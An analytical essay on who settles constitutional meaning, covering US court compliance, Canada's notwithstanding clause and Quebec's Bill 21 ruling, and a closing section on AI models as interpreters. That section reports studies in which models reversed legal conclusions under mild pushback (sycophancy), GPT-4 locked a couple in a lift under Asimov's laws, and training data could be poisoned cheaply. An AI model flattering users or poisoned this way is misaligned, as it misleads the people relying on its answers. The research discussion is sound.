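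Balls & Strikes' *The Trump Justice Department Is Way Too Comfortable Violating Court Orders* (2026) argues that violations have become common, especially in immigration cases. The website belongs to an advocacy group that opposes the administration, and the White House says it obeys court orders. A list of violations also can't show how often officials comply, and Parrillo's study shows that some resistance is old. The more telling change may be that some judges no longer presume that officials have acted properly and told the truth, as American courts normally do. Lawyers call this the presumption of regularity, and *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) catalogues the conduct that has led judges to abandon it. In one of the disputes the Post described, the administration had bulldozed 400 trees on a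 public golf course over a holiday weekend, and the judge said she had trusted the government's lawyers "not to do precisely what you have done".

Officials obey courts partly because their profession expects it, and judges can write short, narrow orders because they expect officials to obey. A judge who no longer trusts the government has to spell out exactly what officials must do, set deadlines and demand reports.

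### A vindication or a misleading count

Goldsmith concludes that the Supreme Court has vindicated its authority. He lists its rulings against President Trump on tariffs, birthright citizenship, the Federal Reserve, the National Guard and deportations under the Alien Enemies Act, and he stresses that the administration accepted all of them. He credits a strategy of "temporizing", or gaining time. The justices moved slowly, ruled for Trump where their own legal views supported it, and ruled against him on a few important questions after his initial burst of action had passed. Goldsmith thinks that a bolder Court might have provoked open defiance, especially in early 2025.

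In *242. The "Independent Court" Narrative*, Vladeck, a law professor who studies the Court's emergency rulings, responds to several of the Court's defenders who had offered this kind of praise. He counts four significant losses for Trump in that term and weighs them against the victories. The Trump administration filed 35 emergency applications in about eighteen months and won almost all of them, including 22 in a row. The Biden administration filed 19 in four years. The orders Trump won, many issued with little or no explanation, let the administration shrink agencies, withhold money that Congress had appropriated, and end legal protection for hundreds of thousands of immigrants. *Slaughter* permanently changed the structure of the government, while most of the losses were, in Vladeck's words, "legally modest".

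In reply to the argument from emergency applications, Goldsmith says that the solicitor general chose which cases to bring. Lower courts blocked the government in well over a hundred cases that he never took to the Supreme Court, presumably because he expected to lose. By one count that Vladeck cites, the justices sided with the administration in 24 of the first 27 emergency orders, or 89 per cent. If a hundred of the cases he didn't bring are counted as losses, the share falls below one in five. But the government presumably also chose the cases that mattered most to it, so neither figure measures how far the courts restrained Trump.

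The four losses do not refute Dahl either. They are more than one would expect from research Farrier cites, which shows that justices on the present Court are far less likely to check a president of their own party, particularly one who appointed them. But Dahl wrote about majorities that make laws. In the tariff, National Guard and *Cook* cases, the Court mainly held Trump to statutes he had not asked Congress to change. It has not yet had to strike down a major law that Trump and this Congress passed together.

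Goldsmith and Vladeck are partly answering different questions. Goldsmith asks whether the president obeyed court rulings, while Vladeck asks whether the Supreme Court deserves to be obeyed. The answer to Goldsmith's question is mostly yes for the Supreme Court's rulings. Vladeck writes that independence may allow the Court to rule against the other branches, "but it isn't why the other branches have to comply". He fears that a Court that answers to nobody will lose public support and then be unable to resist a president when it needs to.

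The strategy Goldsmith praises also makes his evidence hard to interpret. Suppose a president would disobey three of the twenty orders the Court might give him. If the justices can guess which three and avoid giving them, he will obey the other seventeen, and his record will look the same as that of a president who would have obeyed all twenty. Whittington told Goldsmith that the Court has always been very reluctant to give orders that a president might defy.

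The tariff case is some evidence against this suspicion, since Trump cared about few things more. The resistance to trial judges is evidence for it. They can't choose their cases and sometimes have to rule within hours, so caution limits their orders much less, and it is their orders that officials have resisted. This would be expected if the Supreme Court's better record came partly from avoiding orders that officials might resist, but also if officials simply respect the Supreme Court more, as Sauer's answer in *CASA* implied.

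For Alexander and Schauer, delay is a serious drawback because a court that puts off a decision leaves the question unsettled. In November 2026 the justices declined to hear *Trump v. Thakur*. According to Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026), this left in place a western appeals court's ruling against cancelling research grants under two of Trump's orders on diversity programmes. An appeals court in the east had already thrown out an injunction against the same two orders. The government's power to cancel a grant now depends partly on where the university is.

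The events of 2025 and 2026 therefore show that a president with little patience for judges accepted the Supreme Court's judgments, sometimes grudgingly, even those he hated. They provide much less evidence about whether he accepted its opinions as binding where no judgment applied to him, which is what *Cooper* demands. Nobody outside the administration knows whether he obeyed from duty or self-interest, and the difference will matter when obedience no longer serves his interests. If justices avoid rulings that they expect a president to resist, he already has some influence over what the Court declares the Constitution to mean, although no law gives him that influence and nobody can see him use it.

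## Courts whose reading can be overridden

Some countries openly give politicians that kind of influence by law. Their courts interpret a constitution or a bill of rights, but legislators can set a court's reading aside by an ordinary vote (an override) or leave it without effect. So a country does not have to choose between having one final court and letting each branch interpret the constitution for itself. Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands each have a different arrangement, and the leaflet law would fare differently in each.

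### The leaflet law in three countries

Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms has been part of its constitution since 1982. Section 33, the notwithstanding clause, allows the federal Parliament or a provincial legislature to "expressly declare" in a statute that the statute will operate despite certain Charter rights. These are the rights in section 2, which covers religion, expression, assembly and association, and in sections 7 to 15, which cover treatment by police and courts and equality before the law. The clause does not apply to the right to vote or the right to schooling in a minority language, among others. A declaration lasts at most five years, but the legislature may renew it any number of times, for up to five years each time. Since the Charter also requires an election at least every five years, except in emergencies such as war, there is normally an election before each renewal.

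If the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the leaflet law, Dana Reyes would go free and judges would throw out the pending cases. Parliament could then pass the law again with a declaration overriding the Charter's protection of free speech, and courts could no longer refuse to convict new leafleters on free speech grounds. The override cannot apply retroactively, so Reyes would stay free. The prime minister could not revive the law alone, even if he was sure the Court had misread the Charter.

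The United Kingdom has no single written constitution, and its courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. Under section 3 of the Human Rights Act 1998, judges must read statutes compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights "so far as it is possible to do so". Where that is impossible, section 4 allows the higher courts to make a declaration of incompatibility, which leaves the statute in force and does not bind the parties to the case. Ministers may then do nothing, ask Parliament to amend the law, or, if there are compelling reasons, amend it under section 10 by an order that both houses must approve.

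Reyes's lawyers would first ask the court to read the ban as not covering peaceful leaflets. If its wording left no room for that, she could win a declaration and remain convicted. Something similar happened to foreign terrorism suspects the government was holding without trial under a 2001 law. In December 2004 the Law Lords, then the country's highest court, declared the law incompatible with the Convention. The detainees had to wait until Parliament replaced it the following March.

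In the Netherlands, Article 120 of the constitution forbids courts to review whether acts of parliament are constitutional, leaving that judgment to legislators. But Article 94 requires judges not to apply a statute that conflicts with treaty provisions binding on everyone, which include the main rights in the European Convention. A Dutch judge therefore could not review the leaflet law under the Dutch constitution's free speech clause, but could refuse to apply it if it conflicted with the Convention's. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court used the Convention in this way against a tax on assumed returns that many savers never received.

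Attempts to lift the Dutch bar have failed so far. In 2002 Femke Halsema, a member of parliament, proposed letting courts review statutes against some of the constitution's rights. Both chambers passed her amendment once, but an amendment has to pass again after a general election, by two thirds in each chamber, and hers lapsed in 2018. The coalition that took office in 2024 promised to lift the bar and create a constitutional court, but it collapsed in June 2025 without passing an amendment.

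| | Reyes, once a court agrees with her | What legislators must do to keep the law |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Goes free | Amend the Constitution, or wait for the Court to overrule itself |
| Canada | Goes free | Pass it again with a declaration, and renew that every five years |
| United Kingdom | Stays convicted, unless the court can read the ban narrowly | Nothing |
| Netherlands | Goes free, but only under the Convention | Leave the Convention or get it changed |

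What a Dutch court can do for Reyes is much closer to what an American court can do than Article 120 suggests. The British and Dutch governments also have a treaty duty to obey the European Court of Human Rights, which limits what institutions in both countries can do.

### Weak courts and Waldron's case for legislatures

Mark Tushnet calls judicial review of the Canadian and British kind weak-form review. In *Weak Courts, Strong Rights* (2008) he contrasts it with strong-form review, in which only a constitutional amendment or a change of mind by the court can displace a court's reading. Under the weak form, an ordinary legislative majority can respond fairly quickly. Stephen Gardbaum, who calls this the new Commonwealth model, adds that politicians must consider rights before they pass a law. A British minister, for example, has to state whether a bill is compatible with the Convention.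 The court then gives its view, and the legislature has the legal power to make the final decision.

A Canadian legislature that disagrees with the Supreme Court has to pass a statute and defend it in public, whereas a British government that disagrees with a court can leave the law unchanged, and has to find time in Parliament if it wants to comply.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts close to where Alexander and Schauer do. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999) he describes people who need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. Unlike them, he wants elected legislators to choose it. His best-known argument, in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), applies to societies where the legislature and courts work reasonably well, most people care about individual and minority rights, and they disagree in good faith about what those rights require.

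Waldron first considers whether courts get better results than legislatures and finds the evidence inconclusive. He adds that legislators can address a moral question directly, while judges spend much of their effort on texts and precedents. He compares the British parliamentary debates on abortion in the 1960s, which he admires, with *Roe v. Wade*, where the Court gave the moral question a few paragraphs. He then asks which procedure treats people fairly. Citizens who lose a vote in the legislature had the same say as anyone else in choosing its members, but they had no such say in choosing the judges. Courts also decide by majority vote when justices disagree, so moving a question to a court replaces a majority of elected legislators with a smaller majority of unelected judges.

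Waldron objects much less to the British model, which leaves the decision with Parliament. He complains that section 33 makes legislators misdescribe what they are doing. They may sincerely think that the judges have misunderstood a right, but they must announce that their law will operate in spite of that right, which few politicians want to say.

The weakest part of Waldron's argument is its conditions, since supporters of judicial review usually fear that the majority does not care enough about a minority's rights. Waldron replies that the majority in a vote need not be the group whose interests are at stake, and that many people vote against their own interests on questions of rights. This is often true, but his argument offers little to minorities in places where it is not true.

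### Quebec's law on religious symbols

In June 2019 Quebec passed its secularism law, known as Bill 21. It bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, and requires people who give or receive certain public services to uncover their faces. Quebec attached a section 33 declaration before any court had considered the law. Teachers, religious groups and civil liberties organisations sued, arguing that the law discriminated, especially against Muslim women who wear the hijab.

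The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on 27 November 2026. Seven of its nine judges sat. One had recused himself and, according to Lewandowski's *Loi 21 : la Cour suprême donne raison à Québec, sauf pour…* (2026), another withdrew to avoid an even split. The seven wrote four sets of reasons, which total 955 paragraphs according to Double Aspect's *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026). The vote counts below come from *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026) by the Canadian law firm Torys.

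| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there limits on the override beyond its formal requirements? | 3 | 3, with one judge undecided |
| Does section 28, which guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women, stop the override from shielding this law? | 3 | 4 |
| May a court declare that a shielded law violates Charter rights? | 4 | 3 |
| Should the Court make such a declaration in this case? | 3 | 4 |
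| May Quebec forbid members of its legislature to cover their faces? | 0 | 7 |

Quebec therefore kept nearly all of its law. The rule about its legislators was struck down because it violated section 3 of the Charter, which protects the right to stand for election and to serve, and which cannot be overridden.

Chief Justice Richard Wagner, joined by two colleagues, held that a legislature invoking section 33 need only meet requirements of form, as the Court had ruled in *Ford v. Quebec* (1988). According to CBA National Magazine's *La Cour suprême confirme la constitutionnalité de la Loi sur la laïcité* (2026), he wrote that the section lets legislators, not judges, decide whether an override is justified. They need neither a pressing purpose nor an earlier court ruling. But Wagner's account of the clause's history suggests a narrower use. Western Standard's *Senator pushes ahead with bill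 to restrict notwithstanding clause* quotes him as writing that the framers wanted legislatures to be able to preserve laws "found by the courts to be inconsistent with rights and freedoms". No court had ruled on Bill 21 when it was passed in 2019.

Three of his colleagues thought that a legislature could not use the clause to extinguish a right permanently. Because the seventh judge left the question open, *Ford*'s formal test still applies for now.

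### What is a court for, once a law is shielded?

Four judges held that section 33 suspends the usual consequences of violating a right but not the right itself, so a court may still declare that a law violates the right. Such a ruling would resemble a British declaration of incompatibility. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis thought that declarations could "promote democratic accountability" by telling citizens how their representatives had chosen to override rights (quoted in Mach 2026, *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*).

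Wagner and his two colleagues objected that such rulings would be abstract or merely advisory. Maddock's *Judges should stay out of Quebec's notwithstanding clause fight* develops the objection by pointing out that Quebec had nothing to lose and declined to argue that its law was a justified limit on rights, even after the Court asked for written arguments. A court that hears only one side is more likely to get the answer wrong. That is a real drawback, but Quebec chose to stay silent, and if courts could not issue a declaration without hearing both sides, any government could prevent one by refusing to defend its law.

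The Court made no declaration because Justice Sheilah Martin, who agreed that courts could make one, thought it unnecessary here. She would have struck down the main bans under section 28. As in *Apodaca*, the jury case, the outcome did not match the judges' views on the separate questions, since a majority thought that the law infringed Charter rights and that courts could formally declare this.

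Lawyers disagree about what this settled. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the power to make declarations is a holding, because only Justice Nicholas Kasirer squarely addressed the question and answered yes. The number of judges who found the override valid is also uncertain. Torys counts all seven, but the plain-language summary of the Supreme Court of Canada's *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026) lists six, leaving out Martin. In March 2027 nine judges will hear a Saskatchewan case that is mostly about declarations, and Hartery notes that six of them have already split three to three.

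### Other provinces

According to Mach, governments used the clause only a handful of times between the late 1980s and 2018. Since then Quebec, Ontario, Saskatchewan and Alberta have all used it.

- Ontario used it in 2021 to restore limits on political advertising by outside groups after a judge had struck them down. The Supreme Court struck them down again in 2025 under the right to vote.
- In 2022 Ontario used it to stop education workers from striking. Unions threatened wider strikes, and the province repealed the law within two weeks.
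- Saskatchewan used it in 2023 to require a parent's consent before schools recognise a new name or gender identity for a pupil under 16.
- Alberta used it in October 2025 to end a teachers' strike. O Kelly (2026), in *Wither constitutional democracy*, counts four uses there in all, and Alberta's laws on transgender young people are among them.

In Ottawa, Senator Peter Harder has proposed a bill to restrict how the federal Parliament may use the clause. The bill had passed only its second reading in the Senate when the Court ruled on Quebec.

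### Does an override settle anything?

By Alexander and Schauer's standard, which requires only that people act on an answer, Quebec's law settled the question in 2019. A newly hired teacher knew that she could not wear a hijab in class, and most such rules stayed in force while the case went through three courts. Officials did not split between following the legislature and following the judges, because they knew who had the last word on which question. Avoiding that split did not require courts to be the only authoritative interpreters of the constitution.

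A defender of the settlement argument can reply that a legislature that can always have its way is itself the single final decision-maker, and that the Canadian example confirms the need for one. This is partly right, but it abandons the claim in *Cooper* that judges have the last word. An override also decides less than a supreme interpreter would. Quebec's declaration settled what teachers may wear for five years at a time, but it did not establish that the Charter permits the ban, and it bound no other province. Section 33 puts a time limit on legislators much like the one Alexander suggested for mistaken rulings.

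The dispute over section 28 gives the defender a better reply. Someone had to decide how far the override reaches, and the Court did so by four votes to three. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, points out that a draft of section 28 made an exception for section 33, and that the drafters removed the exception after women's organisations lobbied against it. He thinks this plainly shows that the override cannot shield sex discrimination. Wagner discussed the same history and disagreed, and his view prevails. So the Court decides on which rights the legislature has the last word. In Britain the courts likewise decide how far they can stretch a statute's words before a declaration becomes necessary, though Parliament could change that rule too by an ordinary vote.

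These systems give departmentalists less support than they might hope for. Only a legislature can use section 33, and it must do so in a public vote on a statute that names the rights it sets aside. Until it does, a premier or police chief who thinks the Court has misread the Charter has to follow the Court's reading. The clause would not support Jefferson's order to drop the Duane prosecution, or a president's decision to keep charging leafleters after losing in court.

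Critics of overrides say that politicians either never use them or use them too easily. Tushnet himself suspected that the weak form might be unstable, becoming judicial supremacy if legislators always gave way and legislative supremacy if they never did. Britain gives some support to the first possibility. Its courts made fewer than fifty declarations in the Human Rights Act's first two decades. Higher courts overturned about ten of them, and governments changed the law in nearly all the rest. The main exception was the ban on voting by convicted prisoners, which the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep in 2011. The government eventually made a small concession for prisoners on temporary release. Canada also seemed to be moving toward judicial supremacy until 2018, but now seems to be moving toward legislative supremacy.

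How often legislators override matters less than whether they choose the right cases. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a court and a legislature each read a right correctly 70 per cent of the time and err independently. They disagree in 42 per cent of cases, and the court is right in half of those. If the legislature overrides the court every time they disagree, its reading always prevails and the outcome is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if the court's rulings were final. Suppose instead that, in the cases where they disagree, the legislature overrides a third of the court's mistakes and a tenth of its correct rulings. The outcome is then right 74.9 per cent of the time, better than either would do alone.

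Legislators can hardly draw such distinctions before they have read the court's reasoning. Using the clause at the outset, as Quebec did, gives up the information that was supposed to make the arrangement better than a legislature acting alone. It also makes Waldron's fourth condition hard to check. Supporters of the law do have an argument about rights. The secularist group Rassemblement pour la laïcité, in *Jugement de la Cour suprême sur la Loi 21* (2026), cites an earlier unanimous ruling that representatives of the state must be neutral in fact and in appearance. But Quebec never had to defend that argument in court.

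The five-year limit is the remaining safeguard, and it has sometimes worked. In 1988, after *Ford* had struck down a requirement that shop signs be only in French, Quebec used the override to keep that rule for outdoor signs. In 1993, as the five years ran out, it allowed other languages as long as French predominated. English speakers in Quebec, like the education workers in Ontario, were numerous and well organised. Muslim women who want to teach in a hijab are a much smaller group, and Maddock reports that 65 per cent of voters support a ban like Quebec's. Voters re-elected the government that passed the law, and the legislature renewed the override in 2024, so it comes up again in 2029. The school board that led the challenge said it would take its case to politicians and voters. The Rassemblement, which supports the law, says that an override needing renewal every five years is not a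 long-term solution.

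## How consistently AI systems interpret a governing text

Officials can obey an interpreter, and legislatures can override one, only if they know how it reads the text and can expect that reading to hold for a while. Large language models, AI systems trained on huge quantities of text to generate text, can now write a fluent opinion on almost any constitutional question. According to *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), supporters of using them in court think the models are already "good enough" to help judges interpret legal texts, partly because an automated process might be more objective than a fallible person. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that the models already act much like judges, since they have to apply general principles to situations that nobody foresaw.

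Suppose a country's charter contains a free speech clause and people ask an AI interpreter whether the leaflet law violates it. The interpreter could be consistent in four ways:

1. It gives the same answer when somebody repeats the question.
2. It gives the same answer when somebody words the question differently.
3. It gives the same answer after its developer updates it.
4. Its answer agrees with that of competent human readers.

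The Supreme Court has never had to pass the first test, because it answers a question once and publishes an opinion that people then consult. If an AI interpreter worked this way, one published answer could settle the leaflet question even if a second attempt would have produced the opposite answer. Consistency across repeated and reworded questions matters much more if every prosecutor, prison governor and leafleter consults the system separately, because anyone who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question and try again.

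Settlement requires some consistency between versions of an AI system. New cases raise questions close to the old ones, so a new version has to follow the earlier answers much as a court follows precedent. A developer can replace the whole interpreter at once, whereas the Supreme Court usually changes by one justice at a time.

Agreement with human readers matters for Alexander and Schauer's argument from the balance of errors, but not for their argument from coordination. People are also unlikely to keep accepting answers that most of them find absurd.

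### Repeating and rewording the question

A model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Lowering a setting called temperature reduces the randomness. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports a test of twelve models with three prompts, run five times each at a temperature of zero. Agreement between runs never fell below 95.54 per cent, and small models were more consistent than larger ones such as GPT-4o. The researchers did not consider whether the verdicts were correct, and they tested automated judging in general, not legal interpretation.

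Reducing the randomness in a model's output makes its answers more repeatable, but not less sensitive to wording. At a temperature of zero, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 51 per cent and "no" 49 per cent will say "yes" nearly every time, but a trivial change of wording may switch its answer to "no". In some tests of models as graders of text, removing the randomness also lowered their agreement with human graders.

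David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, two supporters of the technology, tested five legal scenarios with 20 machine-written paraphrases of each prompt. The law professor Jonathan Choi then tested the same five with 2,000 paraphrases each. According to *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), he found the models unreliable, in ways that differed from model to model. In their own English-language experiments, Purushothama and colleagues also found that slight variations in a prompt could change a model's interpretation.

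How inconsistent a model appears depends on how researchers measure it. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) criticises a study that used two methods, one based on the probabilities a model gives to possible next words and the other on the model's stated confidence. In one scenario, the first method implied that the answer flipped at least 28 per cent of the time, and the second implied at most 3.5 per cent.

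This difference matters a lot for settlement. If 28 per cent of wordings produce the less common answer, two people who word the question independently will get different answers about 40 per cent of the time. At 3.5 per cent, their answers will differ about 7 per cent of the time. Even the lower figure would be awkward for a criminal law, since about one leafleter in thirty could have relied on an answer that most people never received. Publishing a single answer to an official question would avoid this, but somebody would still have to word the question.

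### Changing the answer under argument

Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, put two constitutional disputes to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The first, from *Dobbs*, was whether every ban on elective abortion before viability (the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb) is unconstitutional. The second was whether to overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), which had let universities consider race in admissions. They told each model to write as a Supreme Court justice, applying the law as it stood in June 2022, and varied the interpretive method named in the prompt. The methods included originalism, which reads the text as the public understood it when it was adopted.

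| Method in the prompt | Are all such abortion bans unconstitutional? | Overrule *Grutter*? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Liberal, with a constitution that changes over time | Yes | No |
| Originalism, described briefly | No | Yes |
| Originalism, with a long account of how often the original meaning runs out | Yes | Yes |

The two models gave the same answer in all eight cases. When the prompt named no method, they followed the precedents then in force, which is what the settlement argument asks of officials. But the abortion answer changed twice as Coan and Surden changed the instructions, and both descriptions of originalism came from people who know the subject well. (Their discussion says that the long description led the models to keep precedent on both questions, but their table of results shows *Grutter* falling.)

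Coan and Surden then gave the models standard objections to each answer, which they write any first-year law student could produce, and asked them to reconsider. Both models reversed themselves in all eight cases. Coan and Surden attribute the reversals to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to produce what the user seems to want.

The evidence is striking but limited. Coan and Surden call it an illustration, not a robust experiment, and say a better one would have used the parties' briefs and hundreds or thousands of queries. The abortion prompt they print also presented only one side's arguments and ended by telling the model to rewrite its decision, which may have seemed like an instruction to change the result. Newer versions of both models came out while the article was in press.

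More recently, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a range of leading models on hard legal questions from real cases. It starts from the idea that a judge must be open to persuasion but also able to make a decision and stand by it. In the larger models, lower persuadability seemed to come from the model having formed its own view of the question. That suggests an improvement on the models that Coan and Surden used, but the study did not assess whether the decisions were any good, and it advises anyone who deploys such a system to check how easily the specific model changes its answer.

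A court can properly change its mind during argument, but its rulings settle nothing if it reopens them for each new complaint. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) treats giving way to challenges after a verdict as a separate kind of failure in AI judges. It proposes a score that combines how often a model reverses itself with whether the challenges push it in one direction. The paper's tests were not legal, but the same score would suit an AI interpreter. The losing party in a Supreme Court case can't keep arguing with the justices until they give way, whereas a user can do this with current chatbots.

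### Comparison with human judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a mock appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The test varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy and little affected by precedent. GPT-4o was influenced by precedent and little affected by sympathy, as were law students who did the same exercise. Best of AI's *AI Judges Follow The Law, Human Judges Follow Their Hearts, Study Reveals* (2025), which condenses a Forbes article, reports that the model followed precedent more than 90 per cent of the time and the students 85 per cent.

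Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to take sympathy into account. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

Posner and Saran later tested GPT-5 on another experiment, which Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run with federal judges. It asked which state's law should govern a claim arising from a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so about half the time. Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, but they admit that a judge who departs from the obvious result under a flexible standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

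A supporter of settlement might see an interpreter that follows precedent regardless of the defendant as close to ideal. It would also be more predictable than judges moved by sympathy. But the CLS summary counts the model's resemblance to students as a limitation, because experienced judges may know when following precedent would be unjust. An interpreter that never departed from precedent would still be enforcing *Plessy*. In University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner expects judges to use AI quietly and wants people involved in close cases.

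Other studies test whether models interpret text as people do, and their results conflict. Purushothama and colleagues found that even the best-matching models only weakly predicted native speakers' answers. *Generative Gap Filling* cites work in which models reproduced ordinary people's legal judgments quite accurately. The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement, since models will score better across many easy questions than on a test built from disputed ones.

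Legal writing was a harder test. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports models' results on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. With access to legal sources, GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, but it scored 37 out of 100 on the written judgment. Claude scored 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8, and none of them passed. One human examiner said of GPT-4.1's ruling that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". These models are also out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The examiner's warning may stay relevant for longer, because people can accept an answer as settled without being able to tell whether it is sound.

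### How much written rules leave open

Some AI developers train their models to follow a written list of principles, which they call a constitution. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and a model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better. The developer trains the final system on those judgments, so the system learns the judging model's reading of the principles.

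*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) examines how far AI systems diverge in interpreting the same text. It begins with an example in which GPT-4 controls a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. Told that a deadly virus was spreading and that everyone must stay indoors, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. Told later that time had passed, it let them out under the same laws, because holding them any longer might do more harm.

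For their main experiment, He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude into rules such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". They took 5,000 real conversations between people and chatbots and asked five openly available models (two generations of Qwen, two of Gemma, and Llama 3.3) whether the chatbot had complied. They measured disagreement with entropy. If a share *p* of the interpreters say that a reply complies and the rest say that it does not, the entropy is

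−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The binary entropy of the judges' votes is 0 when all agree and 1 when they split evenly. Among five judges, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

In a sample of 1,000 conversations, at least one model dissented more than half the time on 20 of the 56 rules. On two of those rules, one about equal treatment and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one model dissented more than 85 per cent of the time. Counting any single dissent is a strict test of consistency, however. If five judges each independently departed from the usual verdict 15 per cent of the time, they would be unanimous in only 44 per cent of cases, but their majority would depart from it in less than 3 per cent. The Supreme Court likewise issues one judgment even though its nine justices often disagree.

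He and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to give the models one of twelve instructions on how to read the rules, based on methods that lawyers use. One instruction was to read narrowly, close to the words, and another was to read broadly, in line with the purpose. On the five rules that had divided the models most, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no instruction. But for the rule about humanity's benefit, only a few of the methods helped.

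Permitting fewer methods of interpretation can sometimes increase disagreement, contrary to the argument that it never can. If eleven methods give one verdict and the twelfth gives another, the entropy of the verdicts is 0.41 bits. Keeping only the twelfth and one of the others raises it to 1 bit. So a charter that prescribes a method of interpretation has to choose one whose users agree.

The second remedy was to rewrite the five rules that had most divided twelve simulated interpreters, each the same Qwen model following a different instruction. A small model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced disagreement among the interpreters. The figures are average entropies over the 5,000 conversations.

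| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
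| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Average disagreement fell by about 87 per cent after the rules were rewritten. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change of meaning, but three of the five rewritten rules replace a duty to do something with a duty not to do something. For example, a soup recipe does not clearly meet a duty to oppose torture, but it does meet a duty not to promote it. Much of the original disagreement may therefore have been about whether the rule applied to the conversation at all, and the new wording ended it by requiring less. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent rules may not be what the drafters intended. The results also show only that one model's readings converged, not that different models would agree.

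### When the developer replaces the interpreter

There is very little evidence on whether a model interprets a text the same way after an update. The study by He and colleagues included two generations of Qwen and Gemma, but its main measures of disagreement pool all five models. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both followed the law strictly in Posner and Saran's studies, which suggests some continuity, although they decided different cases. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Choi's experiment, or of Coan and Surden's, on models released in 2026.

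Outsiders might also alter how an AI system interprets a charter without changing the text. A speaker at the event described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* cited work by Google researchers on planting false information in models' training data, which an attacker could do by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains. She concluded that language models do not read as an ordinary reader would, because of random and arbitrary design choices.

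A developer could keep one version running as the official interpreter, which would preserve its readings, including the mistaken ones. It could also test each new version on a public list of decided cases and reject any version that departed from them without a stated reason. That would give the interpreter something like precedent, but the list would cover only the questions someone had thought to include.

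### Two texts that AI systems already read

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the companies' models should behave, and the models have to interpret them in every conversation. The 2023 list of principles that He and colleagues tested is no longer in use. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which relies mainly on explaining its reasons and cultivating judgment and has few strict rules.

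Anthropic acknowledges in the 2026 text that the document leaves many questions open. Where it needs interpretation, Claude is to choose the reading that makes the document the most coherent version of itself, based on the text, Anthropic's explanations and views on particular cases, and Claude's understanding of the company's broader intentions. This resembles the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should read the law as a coherent set of principles, a connection Caputo also draws for Constitutional AI in general. The instruction gives a model much more latitude than any of the twelve in He's experiment, so different versions of Claude could follow it faithfully and still disagree.

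Anthropic's constitution for Claude prevails over the company's other guidelines when they conflict. If the people and organisations whose instructions Claude follows differ over safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. The reason given is that current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for Claude, not that Anthropic is wiser. This is a content-independent reason of the kind Alexander and Schauer had in mind. Claude may object and may decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not resist correction by illegitimate means such as deception or sabotage.

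Anthropic also anticipated the problem that Coan and Surden found. It gave Claude a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, which are meant to hold even when Claude cannot immediately answer an argument against them. The prohibitions apply to flagrant cases, and Claude uses general judgment in unclear ones. Claude is therefore meant to be most stable where the meaning of the text should be clearest.

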